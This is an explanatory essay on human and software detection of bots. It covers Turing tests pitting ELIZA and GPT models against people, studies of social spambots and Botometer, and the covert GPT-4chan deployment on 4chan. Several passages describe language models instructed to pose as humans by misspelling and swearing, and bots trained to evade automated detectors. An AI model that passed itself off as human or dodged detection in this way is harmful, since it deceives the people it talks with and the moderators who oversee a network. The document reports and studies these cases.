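Eugene's result doesn't show how often the same judges would have accepted a much cruder program. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, addressed this by including ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in each of their own tests. If judges couldn't recognise ELIZA as a program, their verdicts on newer ones would mean very little.

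Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 games for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Visitors to a public website chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and then judged whether it was human. Some partners were people, and the others were ELIZA or language models given various written instructions. The most successful instructions told GPT-4 to be a sassy young person who spelled badly, swore occasionally and wasn't taking the game seriously. The 2024 test used similar instructions, but the judges were 402 paid participants who played once each, so they couldn't learn from practice.

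Jones and Bergen ran a third test in 2025 that followed Turing's original design. The judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person, so guessing would choose the machine half the time. Students and paid participants played 1,023 of these games, each lasting up to five minutes (Jones and Bergen, 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*). A later replication gave judges 15 minutes and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

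| Test | ELIZA taken for the person | Most successful language model taken for the person | Real people taken for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | 22% | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | 22% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| 2025, two partners, 5 minutes | 23% | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 77% against ELIZA, 27% against GPT-4.5 |
| Replication, two partners, 15 minutes | 17% | 59% (GPT-5) | 83% against ELIZA, 41% against GPT-5 |

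ELIZA mostly repeats people's words back to them, yet it did surprisingly well in a 2023 Turing test, beating every version of GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. Jones and Bergen suggest that this was partly because it lacked the marks of a modern chatbot, such as long and helpful answers. Some judges said that their partner was "too bad" to be a current AI model. They noticed the poor answers but, because they knew that machines had improved, wrongly concluded that they were talking to a person.

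Judges in the 2025 test who picked ELIZA over a real person reasoned the same way. Their written reasons included "they were sarcastic" and "I don't think AI would be so rude." Weizenbaum had written ELIZA to be sympathetic, so these judges, unlike the user at Drake, saw hostility that the program's author hadn't intended. ELIZA's replies probably seem rude to someone who isn't expecting a therapist, because a person who answers every question with another question is usually being difficult.

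This mistake wasn't common. Judges identified ELIZA correctly about four times out of five, and in the 2024 test they usually did so because its responses were unnatural and it didn't seem aware of the context. At most, then, about one in five judges took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too bad or too rude to be a machine, and some of that fifth were surely just careless. More time may help judges a little. Among paid participants, ELIZA's score fell from 27% in the five-minute games to 17% in the 15-minute ones, though with so few games the drop could easily be chance.

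A more capable model did not necessarily seem more human. In the 2025 test, GPT-4o had no persona, only some background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that it was human. Judges picked it over the real person 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 scored 36% with the same minimal instruction and 73% when it played an introverted young person who used slang. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won because they made the kinds of mistakes people make, not because they displayed their knowledge.

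Jones and Bergen conclude that judges compare each partner with their ideas of how people talk and how machines talk. A program can do well by resembling their idea of a person or by not resembling their idea of a machine. GPT-4.5 with its persona seems to have done both. ELIZA doesn't talk much like a person, but by 2023 it no longer matched most people's idea of how a machine talks.

### Bad manners and typing errors as evidence

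People's idea of how machines talk comes largely from commercial chatbots, whose developers train them to be helpful and inoffensive. A judge who has met only those chatbots will expect machines to be polite and spell correctly, and will treat an insult or a typing error as a sign of a person. This mistake differs from the outdated base rates in the earlier forum example, because someone who believes that machines are never rude will attribute every rude message to a person, even if machines write most of the messages.

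In 2023, Jones and Bergen sorted 709 of the reasons that judges gave for their verdicts. About 35% concerned writing style and 27% concerned social or emotional qualities. When judges decided that a partner was human, whether it was a person or a machine, they often mentioned spelling and grammar mistakes or said that the partner was uncooperative.

Jones and Bergen also compared sets of instructions that differed only in how many errors the model should make. One version of GPT-4 passed for a person in 50% of games when it made some errors and in 35% when it made few. With another set of instructions, the figures were 24% with few errors and 20% with none. In both comparisons, the version that made more errors passed more often, but some versions played fewer than 100 games, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

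Judges didn't all treat the cues in the same way. Their reasons for deciding that a partner was a machine included perfect spelling, unconvincing misspellings, slang that seemed forced and too much politeness. There was also a category called "too rude", so bad manners didn't make every judge think of a person.

The largest body of evidence on these cues comes from a game that AI21 Labs released in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the game's first month, when more than 1.5 million people had over 10 million two-minute chats with either a stranger or a bot. Players guessed correctly 68% of the time, recognising 73% of human partners but only 60% of bots.

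Many players paid close attention to typing errors and slang, assuming that only people produce them. The designers had anticipated this and told some bots to misspell words. In about 26,000 chats in which someone commented on spelling, players identified bots only 54.7% of the time. One bot, posing as a kind veterinarian in Honolulu, was told to rudely send people to Google if they asked for facts it didn't have, which hid its lack of knowledge as Eugene's rudeness had.

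Rudeness had a larger effect. Players correctly identified 86.7% of human partners who used rude or vulgar language, compared with the usual 73%, but only 52.1% of bots that did so, compared with the usual 60%. Players assumed that bots would be polite, so they also recognised fewer of the very polite people (69.2%) as human. AI21's software ended a chat when it flagged a player's message as abusive, so these figures probably describe fairly mild rudeness.

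It would be easy to conclude that players were wrong to treat rudeness as human. Whether they were depends on how many rude partners were people. Compared with their usual accuracy, players did 13.7 percentage points better on vulgar people and 7.9 points worse on vulgar bots. If $h$ is the share of vulgar partners who are people, the overall change in accuracy, in percentage points, is:

$$13.7h - 7.9(1 - h)$$

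This is positive when $h$ is above about 37%. With equal numbers of people and bots, players would be right about 69% of the time with vulgar partners and 67% with partners in general, so taking rudeness as a sign of a human did not make them less accurate. If bots were nine-tenths of the vulgar partners and players kept guessing in the same way, they would be right 56% of the time, compared with 61% for a similar mix of partners in general.

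Mistakes can also be good evidence that a partner is human, and judges in the 2025 test who relied on them were often right. Verdicts based on what a partner didn't know were among the most accurate, because language models know a great deal and have to feign ignorance to seem like an ordinary person. One judge correctly chose a partner for having made an error.

### People pretending to be machines

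Some players went further than blaming a bad answer on a rude or ignorant person. Jannai and colleagues found that when a bot's messages made no sense and seemed "too dumb", players often decided that a human was imitating a bot. This is the closest the games come to someone mistaking a machine error for trolling, because these players attributed the nonsense to a person who was deliberately trying to fool them.

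It was reasonable for players in that game to suspect that a partner who sounded like a bot was a person imitating one, because many players did this. They opened messages with "As an AI language model" and refused to express opinions, and some copied replies that real bots had given them earlier. The designers had tried to discourage imitation by not telling players what their partners had guessed, but it remained popular. Partners still recognised 75.3% of these players as people, slightly more than usual. When real bots used such phrases, players identified them as bots 67.9% of the time, also more than usual.

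Some of the human participants in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test trolled their judges in the same way, by pretending to be bots, and some judges said they recognized the act. In these games, then, a reply that sounds exactly like a machine can be evidence of a person. But the games attracted people who enjoyed fooling strangers, and pretending to be a bot was an obvious joke in that setting. Few people on a gardening forum have any reason to do that, so a reader who explains a machine-like reply this way will probably be wrong much more often there than in the game.

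### Where nobody expects a machine

Like the players in Morewedge's money games, judges in a Turing test know that their partner may be a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore think that their 2024 results are probably a lower bound on how often people would miss a machine in ordinary life. The story of MGonz supports them, because the program kept a stranger who wasn't expecting a machine talking for an hour and a half, while the same kind of program bored people who were expecting one. Jannai and colleagues say only that people may use different strategies in everyday conversations, where they are less suspicious than in the game.

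A lower bound for these bots may still be too high for others. The researchers told their most successful models to pose as people and described those people in detail. Without such a description, GPT-4.5 succeeded half as often. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human-like but may not be able to work out how to do so. Someone who connects a model to a forum for an honest purpose has little reason to tell it to swear or misspell words, and may well have labelled the account. The model's posts should be easier to recognise as machine-written than those of the bots in these tests, if anyone thinks to ask whether a machine wrote them.

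The errors differ as well. A model that misspells on instruction can still follow the conversation, and people often make the same mistakes. Faulty software may produce something unconnected with the conversation, which is what usually gave ELIZA away. The reply about pear trees and bus timetables is irrelevant, which should make an alert reader suspect a machine, but it is also rude, which suggests a person. We can't reliably predict from the tests which would matter more, because nobody varied the two separately. In the MGonz conversation the rudeness outweighed the irrelevance, but the user had started out believing that he was talking to Humphrys.

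Judges in these tests also had only two answers to choose from, so their verdicts don't show what they would have done about a partner who misbehaved. The 2024 test did have a button for reporting abusive players, and nobody pressed it, although GPT-4's instructions allowed it to make fun of people and swear occasionally. Perhaps nobody met anything worth reporting, since the model wasn't instructed to be cruel and the participants had agreed to play a game.

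Players on the 2023 website learned their partner's true identity after every round, and those who had played more games were more accurate. They may have learned from their mistakes, or people who were bad at the game may have given up sooner. Knowing about language models was associated with better accuracy in 2023, but not in 2024 or in the 15-minute replication. Outside a game, nobody reveals the partner's identity at the end. The user at Drake finished by mocking how slowly Humphrys typed, got one more insult from MGonz, and left without realizing that a program had written the replies.

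## How well people and software spot social bots

Users of a social network can see an account's profile, followers and past posts, while a judge in a Turing test has only a few minutes of conversation. The extra information doesn't seem to help users much in spotting bots built to pass for people. They miss many of these bots and also accuse a fair number of real people. Since people outnumber bots on most networks, the false alarms can easily outnumber the bots that users catch.

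### Old spam and new spambots

During an election for mayor of Rome, one candidate hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. The accounts used stolen photos and invented biographies, and had thousands of followers, most of them real people. They posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and videos, and dozens of people tried to start conversations with them. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted him within minutes.

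Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, call accounts like these *social spambots*. Older spambots are cruder and repeatedly post the same job offers or fraudulent links. To test whether people could recognise both kinds, the researchers paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts as spambots or genuine. Three people judged each account, and the majority verdict counted.

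| Kind of account | Accounts judged | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Older spambots | 1,516 | 91% |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 24% |
| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 92% |

The two high figures are partly due to Cresci and colleagues keeping only participants who did well on test questions about older spambots and genuine accounts. The 24% is an average over very different bots. Participants recognised 51% of a group that advertised Amazon products, but only 8% of the Rome candidate's accounts. Cresci and colleagues had identified those accounts by comparing many timelines side by side, which made the synchronised retweeting obvious, but to a user who comes across just one, it looks like someone who likes quotations and a particular politician.

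Participants in *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is* (Kats and Sharif, 2022) did somewhat better with a more varied set of bots. The 297 participants each judged 20 Twitter accounts from screenshots, half of them bots, and were wrong 31.7% of the time on average. They too misjudged bots more often than other accounts. Kats and Sharif expect people to do worse on a real network, where nobody has asked them to look for bots.

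When asked what a bot was, some participants gave vague answers or confused bots with other things, such as the tracking that websites use to personalise what people see. When such a user complains about "a bot", a moderator can't assume the complaint is about an automated account.

### How many accusations are right

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 accounts on a network are social spambots, and that users judge all the accounts as accurately as the participants in the 2017 study did. The users recognise 24 of the bots. The participants also mistook 110 of the 1,377 genuine accounts (8%) for spambots, so the users make the same mistake with 72 of the 900 genuine accounts. Three out of four of the 96 accounts they identify as spambots therefore belong to real people.

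If $b$ is the share of accounts that are bots, $h$ the share of bots that users recognise and $f$ the share of people they wrongly accuse, then:

$$P(\text{bot} \mid \text{accused}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

The share of accusations that are right depends heavily on $b$. With these hit and false-alarm rates, half of all accusations are right when bots make up a quarter of accounts. In the experiment, about two-thirds of the accounts were spambots of either kind, and 94% of the participants' accusations were right. On a network with few bots, far more of the same people's accusations would have been wrong. An assumed bot share of 10% is reasonable for Twitter at the time, because Kats and Sharif cite an estimate that 9% to 15% of its active accounts were bots.

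The reliability of accusations also depends on the kind of bot. If all 100 bots were older spambots, users would catch 91 of them, and 56% of the accusations would be right. If all 100 resembled the Rome accounts, users would accuse 8% of the bots and 8% of the people, so an accused account would be no more likely than any other to be a bot. These rates come from three people voting, and a single user is probably less reliable.

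### Conversations with language models

The Rome accounts mostly repeated other people's words. Language models let bots join discussions, and researchers at the University of Notre Dame tested whether people could spot them. *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 36 people and 30 bots discussed world politics on a private server running Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. The bots ran on a different model in each of three four-day rounds: GPT-4, Llama 2 or Claude 2. Participants knew that some accounts were bots, but not how many. They identified accounts correctly only 42% of the time.

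The choice of persona affected how often people detected the bots much more than the choice of model, which made little difference. Persona had also mattered more in the Turing tests. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, two of the least detected personas were women who shared political opinions and were good at organisation and strategy. The human participants also had personas, written in the same way as the bots' instructions. This may have made them sound less like themselves and made them harder to recognise as people.

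*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which 1,095 people who hadn't taken part in the experiment read threads from it. They also got 42% right, and most of their mistakes were taking bots for people. Bots had written about 85% of the replies in the original experiment, so a participant who answered "bot" every time would probably have scored far higher. A score below 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are worse than a coin toss at telling bots from people. The participants seem to have assumed that most posts came from people, which is sensible almost everywhere else.

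They also said they felt less comfortable reading posts they thought a bot had written. It's hard to know whether the discomfort caused their suspicion or resulted from it.

Text from more recent models still contains some signs that a machine wrote it. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants picked out the real Reddit conversation in 61% of cases. Many said that the AI-generated conversations were too polite and formal and contained no slang or swearing. Judges in earlier Turing tests relied on the same signs, but a bot that malfunctions by being rude won't show them.

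### Eighty bots among 305 accounts

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent study here because its participants reported suspicious accounts while using a social network. They spent at least half an hour a day for five days on DartPost, a site that imitates an ordinary network. Of its 305 accounts, 80 were bots promoting opinions such as support for a wealth tax or confidence in genetically modified food.

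The programs controlling the bots were trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with rewards and penalties. Training rewarded them for gaining human followers and changing opinions, and penalised them when the site's automatic detector suspended an account, so they had practised avoiding detection by software but not by people. At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they thought were bots. Accurate reports could earn them a bonus, but nobody told them during the experiment which reports were right.

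Over the five days, participants reported 42 of the 80 bots and 35 of the 225 people recruited for the study. They caught just over half the bots, up from 24% in 2017, but wrongly accused about 16% of the people, twice the earlier rate. Only 86 of the 225 people took an active part. If all 35 of those wrongly accused were active, participants accused two in five of the people they could have met in discussions.

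At those rates, users of a network with 100 bots and 900 people would catch about 53 bots and wrongly accuse about 140 people. Only 27% of the accused accounts would be bots, hardly more than with the 2017 rates. The bots and tasks differed too much for this comparison to show that nothing had changed in nine years. But catching more bots won't make accusations more reliable if users also accuse more people.

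Accounts that several people reported were more likely to be bots:

| Number of reports | Accounts | Share that were bots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 17% |
| One | 30 | 47% |
| Two | 19 | 63% |
| Four | 7 | 86% |

The last row covers six bots and one person, so the exact percentage means little, but the trend is what we would expect if participants had some real ability. La Gatta and colleagues also gave more weight to reports from people who were better at recognising bots, which raised the share of correct accusations by about ten percentage points. But they measured each person's skill on the same reports they were testing, so a moderator who weighted new reports by past accuracy should expect a smaller improvement.

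Participants didn't get better at spotting bots between the second day and the fifth. This is understandable, since, unlike players of the Turing-test games, they never found out whether they had been right. Most users of real networks don't find out either, and nobody asks them to list suspected bots every evening, so they probably report far fewer.

### What detection software measures

People find bots hard to recognise, so it seems natural to leave the job to software. Most detection programs learn from accounts already labelled as human or automated. Developers turn each account into a list of numbers, and the program learns which combinations go with each label. The numbers describe the account itself, such as its age and follower count, as well as when it posts, which accounts it interacts with, and what it writes. For example, an account that claims to be in the United States but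 posts at four every morning is a little more suspicious than one that doesn't post overnight.

The best-known program of this kind is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It calculated about a thousand such numbers for a Twitter account and combined them into a score from 0 (like a person) to 1 (like a bot). Anyone with a Twitter account could use it for free. *Botometer 101* (2022) reports around a quarter of a million queries a day. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) examined the logs and found that most queries came from researchers and developers checking long lists of accounts. The service stopped checking accounts in mid-2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data.

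Botometer could miss bots as badly as people did. When Cresci and colleagues tested the early version, it recognised 95% of the bots advertising Amazon products but only 21% of the Rome candidate's bots.

Botometer also mistook many real people for bots. In tests on known accounts, it classified about half the members of the US Congress as bots, along with 18% of Reuters journalists, according to Graphika's *(Don't) Blame it on the Bots* (2025). Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* describes similar errors in Germany, where Botometer flagged 12% of members of parliament and 33% of the accounts of people who worked for the news agency dpa. It also flagged seven of 68 Nobel laureates.

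These people probably resembled bots because they posted often, included many links or kept to one subject. Fans can look even more like bots. Graphika gives the example of K-pop fans, who posted more than 6 billion tweets in 2019. Some of these results may not be entirely wrong, however. Busy politicians use software to schedule tweets, as Ng and Carley (2025) note in *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots*, so an account in a politician's name may be partly automated even though a person decides what it posts. The number of "bots" in any such test also depends on the cutoff the testers choose, because Botometer had no official one.

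Detection programs can also fail on accounts unlike those they were trained on. MIT Sloan describes researchers who sorted bots from people with 99% accuracy using a simple program, and assumed that they had made a mistake. They found that a program trained on one collection of accounts could do little better than guessing on another, because it had learned peculiarities of the first collection that other bots didn't necessarily share.

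Existing detectors also did poorly when La Gatta and colleagues tried them on the DartPost bots. One labelled every account a bot and was right 51% of the time, which implies that about half the accounts in this comparison were bots. The others did not do much better. Detectors were considerably more accurate after training on DartPost accounts, and more accurate still when combined with participants' reports. The most cautious combination missed about a third of the bots, but 87% of the accounts it flagged were bots. People and software often suspected different accounts, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

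Text alone has become a poor guide to whether an account is a bot. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write their posts. Programs designed to detect machine-written text couldn't distinguish these accounts from human ones, but the accounts' interactions with each other revealed them. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues say the accounts came to light only because some accidentally posted tweets showing that a language model had written them.

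The software that Cresci and colleagues eventually used to catch the Rome bots also compared accounts with one another. They wrote out each account's actions as a string of letters, with one letter for each type of action, and looked for long sequences that many accounts shared. This method caught 97% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 2% of the people. A bot can look human on its own and still have the same sequence of actions as hundreds of others. But the method only works on groups of bots that act alike, so it would miss a single faulty program posting about bus timetables on a gardening forum.

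Even a perfect detector would identify only who or what wrote a post, not whether anyone meant harm by it. Ng and Carley note that detection programs don't distinguish useful bots from harmful ones, and warn that a social network relying on them alone could remove legitimate bots.

### Bots on the other side

Users also suspect accounts for political reasons. *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) reports four studies with a total of 1,986 people. American Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to attribute a tweet to a bot when they disagreed with its politics. The bias also appeared in a study that included real tweets from Russian government bots and comparable tweets from people. *Not our kind of crowd!* found that partisanship also affected how well Americans could identify bots. In a survey of 452 Twitter users, people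 tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents.

This may seem to contradict Morewedge's money games, in which people were more likely to attribute a bad offer to a human than to a computer, but a political bot is usually somebody's tool. A Democrat who dismisses a Republican tweet as a bot's may well think that a Republican campaign or a foreign government is behind it. If so, both groups suspected a person of acting badly, but the Democrat suspected whoever was behind the bot. The studies didn't test this explanation. Alternatively, people may find it hard to believe that anyone sincerely holds the opposite view.

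Elmas used Botometer logs to study which accounts people suspected outside an experiment. After removing automated and bulk queries, he counted about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 Twitter accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. The owners of these accounts were more likely than other users to write about politics or cryptocurrency and much less likely to be fans of K-pop or sport. New accounts, which many people regard as suspicious, were under-represented. Elmas warns that Botometer's users may have come across political accounts more often. Most of these Botometer users used English, for example, and may rarely have seen K-pop fans.

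Only 16.5% of the accounts people checked scored 0.8 or more, the range that most Botometer users treated as bot-like. Nearly twice as many scored 0.2 or less. When at least five people had checked an account on the same day, the share with bot-like scores rose to 28%. By August 2026, Twitter had suspended 22% of these accounts, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. Suspicion shared by several people therefore seems to be better evidence than one person's, as it was on DartPost. However, the scores are an unreliable standard, given Botometer's record with journalists, and Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons besides automation.

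Among accounts that were checked several times in a day, those that mainly argued in replies had the lowest bot scores. Elmas suggests that people who suspect a quarrelsome account are usually looking at a human. This is only weak evidence, because the median score for these accounts was 0.48, almost exactly in the middle of the range. But it fits the wider pattern in his data, where accounts with low scores replied to others far more often than those with high scores.

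Some people who call an opponent a bot may not believe it. Elmas cites research by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, which found that people on Twitter increasingly used public bot accusations to discredit and dehumanise others in political arguments. Checking an account privately can't serve that purpose, because nobody else sees it. But moderators receive accusations, and they can't easily tell a sincere suspicion from an insult.

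### A person taken for a machine

Botometer let its users say whether an account was a bot and explain why. In 3,528 of 5,710 responses, users said that the account was human. Their explanations were mostly that the account was their own or that they knew its owner, rather than anything about posting patterns.

Being taken for a bot is in one respect worse than being taken for a liar. People who think someone is lying accept that he has told them something and may want to know why, but if they think a bot wrote a post, they may not believe anybody has told them anything. According to one philosophical argument, this can silence the writer. Warning and objecting are things people do with words, and on some theories of language they succeed only if the audience recognises what the speaker is trying to do. On this view, someone who posts a warning that readers dismiss as a bot's output has failed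 to warn them.

The argument depends on a disputed theory. If a warning requires only the intent to warn and suitable words, the writer did warn readers, who ignored it. Other readers may also take the post seriously. And readers who suspect a political bot often think someone is speaking through it, so they are mistaken about who is speaking. But the practical harm doesn't depend on the theory. If readers associate an opinion or a way of writing with bots, people who share it may get no replies, however sincere they are.

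A moderator who mistakes a person for a bot can do more damage than a reader who makes the same mistake, because the moderator can remove the account. *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* quotes Kyle Kingsbury, a moderator dealing with language models that apply for accounts on Mastodon servers. He worries that "making the wrong decision costs a real human being their connection" to a small community, and says moderators have no reliable way to reject these applications without also rejecting people.

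Moderators therefore have good reason to discount reports that an account is a machine. In the worked example, a moderator who banned every accused account would remove three people for each bot. The reports may be even less reliable where accusations become a habit, as they did on the message board 4chan in 2022, or where people pretend to be machines, as some did in 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But a moderator who ignores all such reports will also ignore a user who correctly notices that a program is malfunctioning. The operator and developer would then not hear about the malfunction, even though the user did not mistake it for the work of a troll.

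The accuracy a report needs depends on what the moderator does with it. In the example, an accusation raises the chance that an account is a bot from 10% to 25%. A 25% chance is far too low for a ban but high enough to justify looking at the account's other posts or asking its owner a question. Waiting for several reports would reduce mistakes, but many accounts will never get a second report. In Elmas's data, 85% of the accounts were checked only once.

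A description of what the account did would help a moderator more than the word "bot". Some of Botometer's users mentioned things the program couldn't detect from one account's public posts, such as scripted private messages or several accounts acting together. Others said somebody seemed to have taken over an account, because its behaviour had suddenly changed. A moderator can check these details even if the user's conclusion is wrong.

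## GPT-4chan: a program taken for government agents in 2022

Someone who suspects a poster on the message board 4chan has very little to check, because users can't register and so have no profile or post history. On /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board, a post does show the flag of the country it seems to come from. /pol/ is 4chan's busiest board, with about 150,000 posts a day according to The Next Web, and much of what people write there is racist or conspiratorial.

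In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, connected a language model to the /pol/ board without telling anyone there. Users noticed its posts appearing in thread after thread under the flag of the Seychelles. They called the poster "seychelles anon" and argued about who it was. Some suspected that government agents were behind the posts.

### One bot, then ten

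Input's *This AI posted on 4chan for days before being unmasked* traces the idea to Elon Musk's claim that Twitter had far more bots than the company's estimate of 5%. Kilcher began to wonder how much online discussion came from bots. He took GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download, and trained it further on 134.5 million posts people had written on /pol/ over about three and a half years. The result, which he called GPT-4chan, predicted what a /pol/ user would write next in a given thread. Kilcher found that it could discuss events from long after its training data ended, probably because the threads supplied the news.

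The AI researcher Andrey Kurenkov reports in The Gradient (2022) that Kilcher first planned a paper treating the deployment as a sort of Turing test, but later dropped the plan. The test would have been unusual because the judges didn't know they were taking part in one.

Press reports credit the bots with about 1,500, 15,000 or 30,000 posts. These figures cover different periods:

| Period | Bots posting | Posts |
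|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | One, under the Seychelles flag | About 1,500 |
| Second 24 hours | Ten | More than 15,000 |
| A further day, after Kilcher changed the bots | Ten | About 13,500 to 15,000 |
| Whole deployment | | More than 30,000, in 7,000 threads |

All the counts come from Kilcher, and they are consistent with each other. Ten bots posting as often as the first would write 15,000 posts a day, a tenth of the board's usual traffic, and Kilcher gives roughly that share for the second day. The range for the last day is an estimate. Subtracting the first two days from 30,000 leaves about 13,500, but *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) puts all 30,000 posts in the two days when ten bots were running, which would leave about 15,000 for the last day. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) mentions only nine bots, presumably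 leaving out the original.

### A spy, a team or a bot

Users started threads to work out who the Seychelles poster was. They began with the volume of posts, 1,500 in 24 hours. No single person could plausibly post about once a minute for a whole day without sleeping. One user, whom Mellor quotes, concluded that "this is many, a team, and they are here for a reason".

Other users said the poster was a bot. That explains the volume of posts just as well, but some users rejected the idea because the replies fitted the conversation. One pointed out that the poster had talked about his "wife".

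A bot that writes about its wife sounds unlikely only to someone thinking of a simple script that repeats prepared lines. A language model trained on posts by married people will sometimes write about a wife, since that is what such people write. The users seem to have had the script in mind. Kurenkov notes that even after they decided the poster was a bot, nobody brought up the idea of a language model. They were choosing among the first three explanations here, and the fourth was the true one:

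| What users saw | One person | A team | A simple script | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post a minute, day and night | Very unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Replies that fit the thread | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Talk of a wife | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Incoherent remarks about himself | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Many replies with no text and no picture | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

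The fourth row comes from Kilcher, who told The Verge (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile*, 2022) that people wondered why somebody from the Seychelles would "make somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". Anyone who already believed a team was writing the posts could take the contradictions as evidence of a team rather than a machine, because several people posting under one flag would contradict each other too.

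Until users noticed the blank replies, a team was the best of the three explanations they were considering. The idea that the team worked for a government came from the users, not from anything in the posts. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, writes that the board sees federal infiltrators as a constant threat, so users had to tell the bots apart from "Fed interlopers".

The users may well have been right to fear that agents were reading /pol/, but they may still have had little reason to think this poster was one of them. People have linked /pol/ to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo in May 2022, so the police have obvious reasons to watch it. But an agent who wants to watch a forum should avoid attention, and posting every minute under a rare flag attracts a lot of it. Only an agent who wanted to influence or disrupt the board would have a reason to post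 so much.

The negative agency bias, which leads people to attribute unpleasant outcomes to somebody's influence, probably had little to do with users taking the bot for government agents. The bot's posts were offensive, but so were the posts around them, and Kilcher told Vice that his bots were among the mildest contributors on the board. Users found the poster strange because it appeared so often.

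A high volume of posts has since become much weaker evidence that a team is behind them. The security company Trend Micro describes an operator who has used Google's Gemini model since September 2025 to write posts in the voice of an American veteran. It concludes that language models put "team-scale work within reach of a solo operator". In 2022 few people outside the field had seen a language model used this way.

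### The blank replies

A real fault exposed the bot. People on /pol/ often reply with a picture and no words. The model had learned only from the text of old posts, where such replies look empty, so it learned to produce empty replies. Because it couldn't attach pictures, it repeatedly posted blank replies.

Here the users read a machine error correctly, and the kind of error probably helped. Readers can attribute an insult or a political rant to spite or a hidden agenda, but a blank reply contains nothing to attribute to either, and a government team has no obvious use for one. Vague or incoherent text might have left the argument unsettled for longer.

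Some invented figures show how one clue could outweigh everything else. Suppose that a user starts out thinking a team four times as likely as a machine. The volume doesn't change the odds, because both would post constantly. The user thinks that fitting replies and talk of a wife are five times as likely to come from a team, and that blank replies are a hundred times as likely to come from a machine. If the clues are independent, the odds of a team against a machine become:

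$$\frac{4}{1} \times 1 \times 5 \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{5}$$

The user should now think a machine is five times as likely as a team. Someone who knew that a language model can write fitting replies would replace the 5 with a 1 and conclude that a machine is 25 times as likely. Not knowing about language models slowed the users down but didn't keep them from reaching the right answer.

Accounts differ on how much the blank replies mattered. The Next Web calls them the biggest clue, and Mellor calls them the single mistake that revealed the bot, but Kurenkov credits the frequency of the posts. Both probably contributed. The frequency drew people's attention, but they couldn't tell from it whether the posts came from a machine or a team.

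After 48 hours, Kilcher says, "it was clear to many it is a bot", and he switched the Seychelles bot off. People on the board had been actively hunting for a bot, but most users hadn't realised that nine others had been posting alongside it for the past day, together writing about nine times as much as it did. The Seychelles flag had let users connect hundreds of posts that would otherwise have seemed to come from different people. The other bots had no such marker, so their posts were hard to tell from anyone else's, like the Rome candidate's accounts when people saw them one at a time. Kilcher then adjusted the bots and ran them for another day.

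Mellor reports that users kept accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher removed his. On the second day, a user who accused a post at random had about a one in ten chance of picking one by Kilcher's bots. After the withdrawal the chance was zero, but nobody on the board could tell. Input quotes one user who wrote, "I'm not even sure I'm not a bot anymore." "Seychelles" became a slang word on the board, which Kilcher called "a good legacy for now".

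### What the suspicious users got right

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video explaining what he had done. He told Vice that it was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". A user who had dismissed the Seychelles poster as a troll had therefore mistaken a program for a person, although Kilcher, who ran the program, was trolling by his own account.

Those who suspected the government were further off, but they were right that no ordinary user could be posting so much and that somebody had a purpose in doing it. They were wrong about who that was, how many people it took and what the purpose was. Kilcher wanted to see what would happen and to make a video about it, and Kurenkov argues that he hoped, or at least expected, to provoke people.

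The users who said "bot" were right that a program wrote the posts, but their answer left out the person who had set it up. *Incident 259*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, lists the main cause as human and the intent as deliberate.

GPT-4chan is weak evidence that people mistake innocent faults for malice, because apart from the blank replies, the program was working as its operator intended. It is better evidence that people who notice something odd first suspect whoever they already fear.

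### The dispute over the experiment

Researchers objected to the deployment mainly because Kilcher had deceived people. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, said no ethics board would have allowed it, because he had exposed people, many of them teenagers, to harmful posts without their knowledge or consent. Stanford professors Liang and Reich (2022) condemned the deployment as irresponsible and deceptive in a public statement that 360 people had signed by 5 July. Vee points out that Kilcher worked outside any university, so no ethics board had the authority to stop him.

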